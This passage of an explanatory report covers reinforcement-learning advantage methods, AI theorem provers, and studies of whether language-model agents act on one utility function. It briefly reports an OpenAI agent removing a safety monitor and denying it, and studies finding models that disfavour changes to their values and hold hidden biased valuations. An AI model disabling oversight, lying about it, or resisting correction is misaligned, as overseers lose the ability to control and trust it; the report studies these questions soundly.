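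where $G$ is the final reward and $V$ is the critic's estimate. If the rewards have a variance of 0.25 and the critic's errors have a variance of 0.30, the result is −0.2. The critic is then adding noise, and EVPO uses the group average for that question. If the result is positive, EVPO uses the critic.

| Task | GRPO | PPO | EVPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 15.6% | 31.4% | 60.4% |
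| FrozenLake (crossing slippery ice) | 23.4% | 61.1% | 68.4% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 14.3% | 25.2% | 30.3% |
| Maths | 37.9% | 37.3% | 41.6% |

PPO did much better than GRPO on the three tasks with many turns and about as well in maths. This agrees with Wei's finding that critics matter more in longer tasks. Each figure is the best score during training on only 32 questions, with 16 attempts at each, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

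Mistral's TETHER method blends the group average with the critic's estimate. It starts with the group average alone and gives the critic more weight as the critic's predictions improve. This limits the damage a poor critic can do but doesn't make its predictions accurate. TETHER beat an ordinary critic on all four tasks that Venkatraman and colleagues tried. It beat GRPO on two of them, tied on one, and did worse on Sudoku.

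### Several rewards at once

Developers usually want more than a correct answer. DeepSeek also rewarded its model for keeping its reasoning in one language, which made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered the model's performance. Adding rewards together is simple, but like the reward hypothesis, it assumes that one number can represent everything the developers want.

In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) found a problem with applying GRPO to summed rewards. Suppose a model writes two answers to each question, and each answer can earn 1 point for being correct and 1 point for following the required format. GRPO adds up each answer's points and then divides by the spread of the totals, so an answer that leads by 1 point gets the same advantage as one that leads by 2. The team's alternative, also called GDPO, calculates a separate advantage for each reward and then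 adds the advantages.

| First answer | Second answer | Total points | GRPO advantages | GDPO advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, bad format | Wrong, good format | 0 and 1 | −1 and +1 | −1 and +1 |
| Wrong, bad format | Right, good format | 0 and 2 | −1 and +1 | −2 and +2 |
| Wrong, good format | Right, bad format | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

(The paper has 0.7071 where the table has 1, because it calculates the standard deviation slightly differently.)

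In the second row, the better answer scores higher on both rewards, and only GDPO gives it a larger advantage than in the first row. GDPO then rescales the advantages across the whole batch so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger. This rescaling preserves the ratio between the rows' advantages.

The third row shows a limit of GDPO. The right answer gains 1 for correctness and loses 1 for format, so the update favours neither answer. The paper describes GDPO as keeping a useful signal in a similar case with three answers, but the advantages cancel there too when the rewards have equal weights. Developers who care more about correctness have to give it more weight.

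Liu and colleagues compared GDPO with GRPO on tool calling, maths and programming, and GDPO did better on all three. On AIME problems, it raised accuracy by up to 6.3% for one model and 2.3% for another, while more answers stayed within the length limit. A simpler fix is to stop dividing by the spread, which also separates the first two rows. In the tool task, a model trained this way learned to make correct calls but didn't learn the format.

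Weighting the rewards may not be enough to set priorities among them. If short answers are much easier to produce than correct ones, a model may learn to be brief regardless of the weight on correctness. Liu and colleagues got better results by giving the length reward only when the answer was correct. nuPlan's driving score similarly cancels the points for comfort and progress after a serious collision.

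Other teams soon adopted GDPO. *APE* (2026) uses it to train a system that rewrites prompts for image generators, and *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses it to train a model that searches for information.

GDPO still merges the rewards into one advantage before each update. Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, argue that conflicting rewards therefore continue to compete. Their method, PRISM, trains a separate sub-policy for each reward, plus one that learns what bad answers look like. All of them share one network and differ in a short learned prefix. Each still learns from a single advantage per answer, but PRISM combines them only when the model writes:

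$$z = \sum_k \alpha_k z_k^{+} - \gamma z^{-}$$

Each $z$ is a set of scores for the possible next tokens, and a higher score means a more likely token. The weights $\alpha_k$ set how much each reward counts, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly the model avoids bad answers.

Suppose a user makes a borderline request and the model can start its reply only with "Sure" or "Sorry", ignoring the sub-policy for bad answers. The helpfulness sub-policy scores "Sure" at 2 and "Sorry" at 0, while the safety sub-policy scores "Sure" at 0 and "Sorry" at 3. With equal weights of 0.5, the totals are 1 for "Sure" and 1.5 for "Sorry", and the model starts with "Sorry" 62% of the time. With weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, the totals are 1.4 and 0.9, and it starts with "Sure" 62% of the time. Developers can change the weights without retraining the model.

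Liang and colleagues tested PRISM on science questions with three small models. Their overall score averages accuracy, correct formatting and the share of answers with both. PRISM beat the best alternative by 17.8 points on one model, mostly because far more of its answers had the right format, and by 0.6 points on another. The paper reports a lead of 8.0 points on the third, but the individual results it lists give only 2.6. PRISM also needs more computation per token because every sub-policy has to score the options.

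## Theorem proving by value-guided search and by written reasoning

Mathematics is one of the few fields where engineers have tried both designs on the same problems. Some programs build a proof step by step and use a value estimate to decide which unfinished proof to extend. Others write a long argument or a complete proof, much as a coding agent writes a program, and repair it when it fails.

Many of these programs write their proofs in Lean, a *proof assistant*, which is a programming language that checks mathematical arguments. Lean lists the *goals* that remain to be proved. A command called a *tactic* replaces a goal with simpler ones, and the proof is complete when no goals are left. For example, suppose the goal is to prove that n² + n is even for every whole number n. One tactic splits this into two goals, one for even n and one for odd n. Another instead rewrites the expression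 as n(n + 1), leaving the single goal of showing that the product of two consecutive whole numbers is even.

Lean either accepts a finished proof or rejects it, so developers can use a reward of 1 or 0 without training a reward model that a policy might learn to exploit.

### AlphaProof searches one step at a time

Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes AlphaProof as a language model combined with AlphaZero's learning method. The network first learned to predict the next tactic in human-written proofs. DeepMind then used a version of Gemini to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. AlphaProof used tree search to try to prove or disprove the translated problems, and each verified proof became training data.

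In this search, proof states take the place of board positions and tactics take the place of moves. The network suggests tactics and estimates how hard the rest of the proof will be. Go has no equivalent of a tactic that splits a goal, because all the resulting goals need proofs. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains that AlphaProof judges such a tactic by its hardest goal, since the longest branch determines when the proof is finished. If we count difficulty in steps, this gives a version of the Bellman equation:

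$$\text{steps}(g) = \min_{\text{tactics}}\Big[\,1 + \max_{\text{new goals } g'} \text{steps}(g')\Big]$$

Suppose the network estimates 3 more steps for even n, 5 for odd n, and 4 for the product of neighbours. Splitting the claim is scored at 1 + 5 = 6 steps, counting only the harder case, and rewriting it at 1 + 4 = 5, so rewriting looks better. If the search explores the split, it works on odd n first, because proving the easier case would be wasted effort if the harder one turned out to be impossible.

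Errors in the value estimate do less damage in theorem proving than in Go. KataGo lost games because its value estimates were wrong for positions with rings of stones. A bad estimate can make AlphaProof waste time or miss a proof, but Lean still rejects any invalid proof.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. A separate program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 out of 42 points, one short of a gold medal.

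The programs solved one problem within minutes but needed up to three days for others, while contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours. People translated the problems into Lean by hand. During the contest, AlphaProof generated variations of each problem and trained on its proofs of those variations until it could solve the original. The score therefore reflects this extra training as well as the search.

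### Aristotle adds a written plan

*Aristotle* (2025) describes a second search-based system, built by the company Harmonic. One large language model both proposes tactics and estimates value. It learns to estimate value from goals that earlier searches proved, and from nearby goals that they disproved or failed to prove after much effort.

The search uses a variant of AlphaGo Zero's selection score. It picks the tactic with the best optimistic estimate, then works on whichever resulting goal has the worst pessimistic estimate. It can also try to prove a goal's negation, which lets it abandon false goals early. The program merges equivalent states reached by different routes to avoid searching them twice.

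Aristotle also writes a proof in ordinary language, breaks it into *lemmas* (smaller results that build towards the theorem) and translates their statements into Lean. It then searches for a proof of each lemma. If the theorem remains unproved, the language model revises the list, keeping the lemmas already proved. Like AlphaProof, Aristotle can retrain on its attempts at the problem it is trying to solve. Harmonic found that retraining solved problems that the original model could not solve with the same amount of search.

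Aristotle solved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO, enough for a gold medal. It used a model with more than 200 billion parameters and ran many copies of the lemma process in parallel. The value function guides the search for each lemma, but the overall plan comes from written reasoning, so Aristotle combines the two designs.

### Seed-Prover writes whole proofs

ByteDance's *Seed-Prover* (2025) describes a system that entered the same contest and wrote its Lean proofs without value-guided search. Seed-Prover writes a complete proof, starting with lemmas, and revises it when Lean reports errors. ByteDance trained it with a reward of 1 for a proof that Lean accepted and 0 otherwise, with a penalty for skipping the lemmas. The training method, VAPO, includes a critic, so Seed-Prover used a value estimate during training but not at run time.

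By revising its proofs, Seed-Prover solved one problem from the 2022 IMO with a budget equivalent to between 64 and 256 complete proofs, compared with up to 8,192 attempts without revision.

For the hardest problems, Seed-Prover starts with about 5,000 conjectures that might help and tries to prove or disprove each one. Over several days it collects thousands of proved lemmas. It ranks them by how rarely its attempts to prove them succeeded, how relevant they seem and how long their proofs are, then uses the best few hundred in the main proof. This ranking uses a score computed at run time, but the score estimates how useful a lemma will be, not how close a proof is to completion.

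Seed-Prover and its geometry program had solved four problems by the 2025 deadline, and a fifth proof arrived afterwards.

The geometry program is a rare test of removing a value function. ByteDance trained one network to suggest extra points and lines for a diagram, and another, the value function, to predict how many steps remained. In extensive searches, large errors in the value function's predictions could make the results worse, so the team removed it. The final program ranks partial solutions by the probability the first network assigns to their steps. It solved 43 past IMO geometry problems, compared with 42 for AlphaGeometry 2. The program still needed search, because generating all the extra points and lines at once worked much worse.

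OpenAI and Google DeepMind also reached gold level in 2025, with solutions written in ordinary language and graded by human judges. According to Harmonic, OpenAI used a general-purpose reasoning model, and DeepMind used a version of Gemini Deep Think that it had fine-tuned for mathematics. It is unclear from these descriptions whether either company used a critic in training or a learned score to choose among drafts.

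Researchers outside those companies got a similar result with a procedure they published, in which a language model writes a solution, checks it for errors and revises it. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that the procedure solved five of the six 2025 problems with models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, far more than the same models solved without it.

### Perfect scores in 2026

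Xiaohongshu (also called RedNote) and Huawei announced perfect scores at the 2026 IMO. *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that the best AI scores the year before were 35 out of 42. Xiaohongshu calls its system a large language model, but InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026) covers the results and not the systems' designs. The scores are therefore weak evidence for either value-guided search or written reasoning.

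Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026), in *h1*, provide better evidence because they describe exactly how their program works. It puts an ordinary language model in a loop:

1. The model edits a Lean file and sees the errors and remaining goals after every edit. It can also search Lean's library and test fragments of a proof.
2. When the model submits the file or runs out of turns, a checker compares the proof with the original statement.
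3. If the proof fails, a language model summarizes what worked and what didn't, and the next round continues from the current file.

No step in h1 assigns a value to an unfinished proof. The system solved all six 2026 problems with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for about $8 each, and with Gemini 3.1 Pro for about $54 each. As in earlier years, the programs received the problems already translated into Lean.

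| Olympiad | System | Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | Value-guided search, plus a geometry program | 4 of 6 |
| 2025 | Aristotle | Value-guided search within a written plan | 5 of 6 |
| 2025 | Seed-Prover | Whole proofs with revision | 4 of 6 by the deadline, 5 later |
| 2025 | OpenAI's model and Gemini Deep Think | Solutions in ordinary language | 5 of 6 |
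| 2026 | h1 with GPT-5.6 Sol | Repeated edits with feedback from Lean | 6 of 6 |

The table shows that a system can reach the top level without a value estimate at run time. But the language models also improved greatly between 2024 and 2026, so search may not be what limited the earlier systems.

### Comparing designs with the same language model

In December 2024, *Formal Mathematical Reasoning* raised the question of whether proof search was necessary and reported no known systematic comparison between search and writing whole proofs. AlphaProof Nexus, a newer DeepMind system, makes a partial comparison possible. Its full version develops many proof sketches in parallel, has language models rate them, and can use AlphaProof. Its basic version is a simple loop like h1. The Decoder reports that AlphaProof Nexus solved nine of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

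Moalla and colleagues ran h1 on some of these problems with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model AlphaProof Nexus used. The table covers the five problems that every system solved at least once.

| System | Success rate | Average cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| Full AlphaProof Nexus | 76% | $317 |
| Basic AlphaProof Nexus, three attempts | 75.4% | $191 |
| h1, one long attempt | 82.5% | $121 |

This is the closest available test of adding value-guided search to a strong language model, and the extra components don't seem worth their cost on these problems. But the comparison covers only five problems, and the costs exclude attempts that never led to a proof. The full system also differs from the simple loops in several ways, so we can't attribute the result to AlphaProof's value function. On a sixth problem, full AlphaProof Nexus found a proof, while all 16 of h1's attempts timed out in Lean.

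*OEIS Open* (2026) is a larger but less controlled comparison, covering 492 conjectures about number sequences. AlphaProof Nexus had proved 44 of them, or 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 30%, GPT-5.5 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 22%, each running in a simple loop with a limit of $50 per conjecture. The overall costs were similar, but the language models were different, and better models could account for the whole gap.

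Details unrelated to search can matter just as much. Moalla and colleagues compared h1 with AxProverBase, another simple loop, which rewrites the entire proof after each round of feedback. With the same model and a $20 limit per problem, h1 solved 69 of 100 university competition problems and AxProverBase solved 18. A search-based prover could therefore beat a badly designed loop, or lose to a well-designed one, for reasons unrelated to its value function.

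### Value functions in newer provers

Some engineers are still adding value functions. *Compile to Compress* (2026) describes a prover that writes whole proofs and repairs them, so that each failed proof can lead to several revised ones. Choosing at random which version to repair next wastes effort on hopeless attempts. The engineers therefore trained a value function on pairs of attempts to predict which was more promising. The program picks an attempt with a probability that grows with its value:

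$$p_i = \frac{e^{V_i}}{\sum_j e^{V_j}}$$

If two attempts have values of 2 and 1, the program selects the first one for repair 73% of the time. The new searches then supply training data for the next version of the value function. This method combines the two designs, since the model writes complete proofs and the program uses a single number to direct the search among them.

Search may be most useful for smaller models. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) proposes search as a way to keep these models from getting stuck on one approach. *NanoProof* (2026), an open-source prover that searches step by step, proved 50.8% of the problems in a standard test set with less than a ten-thousandth of AlphaProof's computation. But the strongest provers now solve almost all of that set, so results on it are weak evidence of how well a prover would do at research mathematics.

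### Proofs of open problems

In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. The solution proves that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) credits the solution to an internal system. According to Moalla and colleagues, the run involved about 10,000 agents exchanging millions of messages over 88 hours.

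This sounds more like written reasoning on a huge scale than like AlphaProof's search through tactics. But we can't tell from it whether a learned score helped the agents decide which ideas to pursue, or whether a critic helped train the model. So although the proof is strong evidence of what AI can do in mathematics, it is much weaker evidence about which design made the proof possible.

The h1 results are smaller but easier to interpret. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the h1 loop settled eight of 236 problems listed as open, again without assigning a value to any partial proof. Moalla and colleagues note that larger projects, such as a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, don't fit in the single file that h1 edits and need many agents working in parallel.

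*LeanMarathon* (2026) tested an agent system on two such longer jobs, translating published proofs into Lean, and the system completed both. Aristotle, given the same material, ran for 40 hours on one and 24 on the other and left gaps in each. But an earlier version of LeanMarathon also stalled, with 26 gaps left, so organizing the work well may matter more here than whether a system uses value-guided search.

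### How much the checker contributes

Lean provides some of the guidance that would otherwise have to come from a value function. When a written proof fails, Lean still produces error messages, a list of remaining goals and perhaps some finished lemmas, which the model can use to fix the proof without estimating its chance of success. In one of its written arguments, Aristotle confused sequences that always decrease with sequences that decrease at some point, then corrected the mistake while translating the argument into Lean. Business plans and diplomatic negotiations have no such check, so a value estimate might be more useful there, though it would also be harder to train.

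The 2025 solutions in ordinary language show that capable models can solve contest problems without Lean when the proofs are short enough for a person to grade. Automatic checking matters much more for long research proofs.

Even a perfect checker only confirms the statement it was given. While working through the list of open problems, h1 disproved a Lean version of the Poincaré conjecture that was false because it was missing a condition. Mathematicians had proved the actual conjecture two decades ago. A system rewarded for resolving the Lean statement would have received full reward for solving the wrong problem, with or without a value function.

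## Whether language model agents act as if they had one utility function

The h1 prover and OpenAI's Codex are *language model agents*, which run a language model in a loop with tools. Neither loop contains a value estimate, but such an agent could still act as if it were maximizing a utility function, provided its choices all fit one stable ranking of outcomes. A utility function fitted to those choices would then predict what the agent will do in new situations.

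### One episode of a coding agent

Suppose an online shop sometimes charges customers a cent too much, and the owner asks a coding agent to fix it. The episode might go like this:

1. The program sends the model its instructions, a list of tools and the owner's request.
2. The model writes that rounding is a likely cause, and requests a search of the code for the word "round".
3. The program runs the search and adds the results, which mention two files, to the text.
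4. The model asks to read both files, then rewrites a line so that the shop rounds the whole bill instead of each item.
5. The model requests a run of the shop's tests. One fails, and the program adds the error message to the text.
6. The model corrects the other file, which relied on the old rounding. The tests now pass, and the model writes the owner a summary, which ends the loop.

At every point the network gives each possible next token a probability, and the program draws one token according to those probabilities. In step 2, the model might have a 70% chance of starting a search, a 20% chance of opening the tests and a 10% chance of asking the owner a question. These probabilities correspond to AlphaZero's policy output, but the network has no equivalent of AlphaZero's value output.

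The 70% has several causes. The model learned from text in which programmers hunt for rounding errors, and training with rewards then strengthened habits that led to working code. The prompt matters too. If the owner's instructions include "ask me before you change anything that affects prices", the chance that the model asks first might rise from 10% to 95% without any change to the network.

Developers can add a score to the loop, for example by having the model write five fixes for the bug and keeping the one that a second network scores highest. The choice then depends partly on a value estimate computed at run time, but the basic loop works without one.

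### Priorities in words

Developers also influence these probabilities by writing down how a model should behave and training it to comply. The 29 October 2026 version of OpenAI's public description, the Model Spec, has five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement for situations that their instructions don't cover.

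The Spec gives its five values no numerical weights and mostly ranks sources of instructions instead. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within both. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes how easily different principles can be overridden. Instructions at the highest level, called root, can come only from the Spec itself. Users can explicitly override user-level principles, and context can implicitly override guidelines.

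OpenAI's Model Spec is closer to a rulebook than to a weighted sum. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) gives an example from the Spec in which an agent pays bills automatically but checks with the user if a payee's bank details have changed. A utility maximizer could reach the same decision by calculation. If it assigns a utility of −5 to a delay and −1,000 to paying a fraudster, asking is better whenever the chance of fraud exceeds 0.5%. The Spec's agent can decide without these numbers, because the Spec requires it to ask or state its assumption when it recognizes that the situation is unclear and a mistake would be serious.

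In another example, a user wants to send an angry email. The model may point out that the user could regret it, but OpenAI doesn't want the model to treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. An agent that maximized its own estimate of the user's long-term happiness would have a reason to hold the email back.

Ranking the sources of instructions doesn't settle conflicts between principles at the same level. Mowshowitz points out that the five values often conflict, and complains that many of the new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons. Such examples don't teach a model much about hard cases, so it decides those using whatever trade-offs it learned in training.

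Whether an observer could still fit one utility function to an agent that follows the Spec perfectly depends on how the observer describes the outcomes. An agent that argues for a new bypass at one user's request and against it at the next user's has no stable ranking of "bypass" and "no bypass". A utility function that ranks outcomes by whether the current user gets the help they asked for fits both conversations, but an observer can't use it to predict what the agent will say about a bypass without reading the request.

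The Spec is also better evidence of what OpenAI wants than of what its models do. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI admitted its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document. A week earlier, the company had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

### Neurons that predict success

A network could estimate value internally even though the loop around it doesn't. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for such estimates in small open models. Part of their motivation is an equation from a version of reinforcement learning that pays the policy a bonus for keeping its choices varied. For the best policy under those terms,

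$$\log \pi^*(a\mid s) = \frac{Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)}{\tau},$$

where $\tau$ is the size of the bonus. The right-hand side is the advantage of the action divided by $\tau$. If $\tau$ is 0.1 and the coding agent searches with a probability of 70% and opens the tests with a probability of 20%, searching must be worth 0.125 more.

This equation alone proves very little about language models. If we define the reward for each token as $\tau$ times the logarithm of its probability, then every policy is the best policy for its own reward, even one that writes gibberish. This is the same problem we saw with the twitching creature. Xu and colleagues offer the equation only as a reason to look inside the network.

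Each layer of a language model turns the text so far into a long list of numbers, and Xu and colleagues call each position in the list a neuron. They trained a small separate network, a *probe*, to read one layer's list and predict whether the model would get a maths problem right. The probe learned as a critic does, by matching each prediction to the next one and the last prediction to the result. It predicted about as well after they cut its inputs to fewer than 1% of the neurons. They call the remaining inputs *value neurons*.

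The probe is only modestly accurate at the start of an answer. Xu and colleagues paired questions a model would answer correctly with questions it wouldn't, and checked which one the probe rated higher before the model had written anything. Across four models and two sets of questions, the probe was right 67% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing and 62% for using question length alone. For one of the models, question length was the better predictor on both sets. By the end of the answer, the probe's accuracy was above 80% in most cases.

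Xu and colleagues used a second probe to look for prediction errors. They measured these by stopping the model after each paragraph and having it finish the solution several times. If 30% of the completions succeed before a paragraph and 80% after it, the paragraph has a prediction error of about +0.5. Again, a few neurons were enough to predict the errors. The team named them *dopamine neurons*, after the brain cells that respond to unexpected rewards. In one example, a neuron's activity peaked when the model found the crucial step of a solution, and in another it dropped when the model made a logical mistake.

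To test whether the model needs its value neurons, the team set 1% of the neurons in a single layer to zero. For comparison, they also zeroed random neurons, neurons that a similar probe used to predict the next token, and neurons selected by Wanda, a method for finding the important parts of a network. The table shows the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model on a maths test, where it normally scores 75.2%.

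| Layer | Value neurons removed | Random neurons removed | Next-token neurons removed | Wanda's neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 76.4% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 76.8% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 77.4% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 75.2% | 73.4% |

Removing the value neurons from layer 2 also cut the score on an easier maths test from 93.0% to 52.8%. Scores on two tests of factual recall hardly changed, with one rising by 3.6 points and the other falling by 3.0.

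This looks like a run-time value estimate by the deletion test from the corridor example, since the model fails without it. But that test works only if the deleted numbers contain nothing besides the value estimate. Xu and colleagues warn that value neurons may overlap with neurons whose activity is unusually large, and a network may depend on those for many purposes. The same damage could also ruin a long calculation but leave a short factual answer intact. They mention "causal evidence" in the abstract, but in the body they call these results preliminary and not conclusive.

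Even a perfect prediction of success wouldn't be a goal. A student can expect to fail an exam without wanting to, or know that a different answer would score better and still write what they believe. To show that a model chooses by expected success, researchers would have to raise the expectation attached to one option and see the model switch to it. Setting neurons to zero shows only that the model performs worse without them. The expectation also applies only to the problem at hand, as with the robot value functions that estimate how soon a shirt will be folded, so it doesn't rank maths problems against anything else.

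Xu and colleagues used the dopamine probe's predictions to select text, having models write four candidates for each paragraph and keeping the one that the probe scored highest. Average accuracy across three models was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% for a random candidate and 67.3% for the one the model itself rated most likely to be correct. If the models had already been fully using the information the probe reads when they wrote, the probe should have added little. As with Leela's value output and the leftover PPO critic, the policy alone didn't make full use of a useful estimate.

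### Asking models what they prefer

Researchers can also study a model's choices without looking at its internals. The best-known attempt is the utility-fitting method of Mazeika and colleagues, introduced with the pet parrot example at the start of this report. They applied it to 23 language models of different sizes, using 500 written descriptions of outcomes.

One test looked for *cycles*, where a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. No utility function can represent a cycle. A model that chose at random would produce cycles in a quarter of triples. The rate fell steeply as models became more capable, and was below 1% for the largest. Larger models were also more decisive, and utilities fitted to some of their choices predicted the others more accurately.

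Further tests asked whether the utilities behave as a maximizer's should:

- **Gambles.** A 50% chance of $100 should have a utility halfway between those of $100 and nothing. Larger models came closer to this. They also did so when they had to supply the probabilities themselves, for example by rating a party's election victory consistently with their ratings of its possible candidates.
- **Means to an end.** If one situation leads to a good outcome 70% of the time and another does so 20% of the time, and the good and bad outcomes are worth 1 and 0, the situations should be worth 0.7 and 0.2. This is exactly what a value function would assign. The utilities of larger models fitted this pattern better, and the fit disappeared when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic.
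- **Free choices.** The models also answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire at a particular museum. The largest picked the option with their highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in language models, and some of what they found is unpleasant. They fitted a curve to each model's utility for $N$ units of a good,

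$$U(N) = a\ln N + b,$$

and used the curves to calculate exchange rates. If two goods have the same $a$ and their $b$ values differ by $2.3a$, one unit of the first is worth ten units of the second. GPT-4o's choices implied that one life in Japan was worth about ten in the United States. The same model may deny such a preference if someone asks it directly.

### Can text alone explain the pattern?

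These results are evidence that models don't answer such questions at random, but they are weaker evidence that one utility function guides what an agent does.

The first difficulty is the forced-choice format, which records a preference even if the model has none. Some models also favour whichever option comes first. Asking in both orders cancels this bias in the fit, because if a model always picks the first option, each outcome wins half of the time and the two get equal utility. But the model's two answers still contradict each other, and an agent gets the question in only one order, so that order can determine what it chooses.

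Coherent answers also have a simple explanation that involves no goal. In most writing, health is better than illness and peace is better than war. A network that predicts text well should reproduce this ranking, and a better network should do so with fewer mistakes. In support of this explanation, the utilities of different companies' models became more alike as the models improved, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping training text is the cause. They argue that the utilities nonetheless have too much structure to be only borrowed opinions. That may be true, since a ranking learned from text could guide actions as well as any other, but we can't learn from forced choices whether it does.

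The museum questions come closer to testing how models act, because the model names its own answer. But nearly 40% of the answers were something other than the top-ranked option, and the model only had to write the name of a painting. The results on *corrigibility*, a system's willingness to accept changes to its values, also come only from written answers. Larger models gave lower ratings to futures in which their strongest preferences had reversed. Mazeika and colleagues note that this doesn't show current models actively resisting such changes.

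A model's actions can differ from its written answers. In the household experiments described earlier, Claude models behaved much better in writing than when they controlled a simulated robot. A utility function fitted to the written answers would have predicted the robot's behaviour badly.

One of the utility results suggests a preference that changes over time. Mazeika and colleagues offered models $1,000 now or a different sum later. GPT-4o's choices closely fitted hyperbolic discounting, a pattern also common in people. For example, a chooser might divide any sum by one plus the number of months until payment. It would take $1,000 now over $1,500 in a month, because the later sum counts for only $750. If both payments are delayed by a year, they count for about $77 and $107, so the chooser prefers the $1,500. Once that year has passed, it will switch to the $1,000.

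Under the fifth axiom behind the reward hypothesis, adding the same wait to two futures should never reverse a preference between them. The experiment always offered the $1,000 immediately, so it doesn't show whether adding a wait to both options would reverse GPT-4o's preference.

### Do agents fail the same way twice?

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, approach the question through mistakes. If an agent consistently pursues a wrong goal, it should go wrong in the same way each time. If it goes wrong differently on every attempt, no single goal explains the failures. They had models attempt the same task repeatedly, usually at least 30 times, and split the error into two parts:

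$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}, \qquad \text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

Bias is how far the average attempt is from the correct result, and variance is how much the attempts differ. An error-incoherence of 0 means the mistakes are always the same, and 1 means all of the error comes from variance.

In the coding benchmark SWE-bench, agents fix real bugs and unit tests check the result. Suppose a task has ten tests and two agents each pass eight on average. The first agent always fails the same two tests. Its squared bias is 0.2 and its variance is 0, so its error-incoherence is 0. The second agent passes each test 80% of the time. Its squared bias is 0.2² = 0.04 and its variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so its error-incoherence is 0.16 / (0.04 + 0.16) = 0.8.

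The team tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models on science and general knowledge questions, SWE-bench, and questions about AI safety. Most consistently, error-incoherence was higher when models reasoned for longer or took more actions.

Harder tasks take longer, so difficulty could explain this. Hägele and colleagues therefore also compared agents' attempts at the *same* task, splitting them into a half with fewer steps and a half with more. The two halves were about equally accurate on average, but the longer attempts had clearly higher error-incoherence, meaning their failures varied more.

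An attempt may run long because it has already gone wrong, so longer reasoning doesn't necessarily cause scattered mistakes. Giving models a larger reasoning budget improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. This fits the idea that an unusually long attempt is more a sign of trouble than a cause of it.

The effect of model size was mixed. Among Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, larger ones had lower error-incoherence on easy questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. The team also trained small transformers to imitate a program that moves step by step to the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger transformers came closer to the lowest point, but their bias (consistent error) fell faster than their variance (inconsistent error).

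Averaging several attempts reduces the variance but doesn't change the bias. If squared bias is 0.05 and variance is 0.15, averaging three independent attempts cuts the variance to 0.05, so the error halves and error-incoherence falls from 0.75 to 0.5. The researchers confirmed this pattern with up to 32 answers from o4-mini. The shop's coding agent could use this method by comparing several drafts before changing anything, but averaging can't correct an action the agent has already taken, such as sending a payment.

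### What the measure leaves out

Hägele and colleagues suggest that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They illustrate this on their blog with an AI that means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry. Critics objected to both the definition and the conclusion.

In ordinary language, an incoherent agent undermines its own plans, but error-incoherence measures whether separate attempts fail in the same way. A broken program that gives the same wrong answer to everything scores 0, while an agent that skilfully pursued a different harmful goal on each attempt could score close to 1. The researchers accepted that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and revised their post to clarify that the term concerns the make-up of errors.

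A ratio also hides the size of what it divides. For a single test that an agent passes with probability $p$, the SWE-bench measure gives

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{(1-p)^2 + p(1-p)} = p.$$

The error-incoherence equals the pass rate. An agent that improves from passing each test 50% of the time to passing it 90% of the time goes from 0.5 to 0.9, although anyone who uses it will find it more dependable. The comparison of shorter and longer attempts largely avoids this problem, because the two halves had similar scores. The question is more serious for comparisons between weaker and stronger agents. (The Qwen3 comparison used multiple-choice questions and a different formula for the error, so this exact equality doesn't apply there.)

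The dispute over the conclusion is mostly about what kind of evidence applies to much more capable systems. Bias on a science question usually means that the model doesn't know the answer, so critics argue that it is weak evidence about a model that knows what people want and aims for something else. They add that AI companies are working hard to build agents that stay on course through very long tasks. The researchers replied that companies train models to make fewer errors, which doesn't determine what kind of errors will remain. They also trust measured trends more than thought experiments, and point out that an agent's hidden goal would show up as bias.

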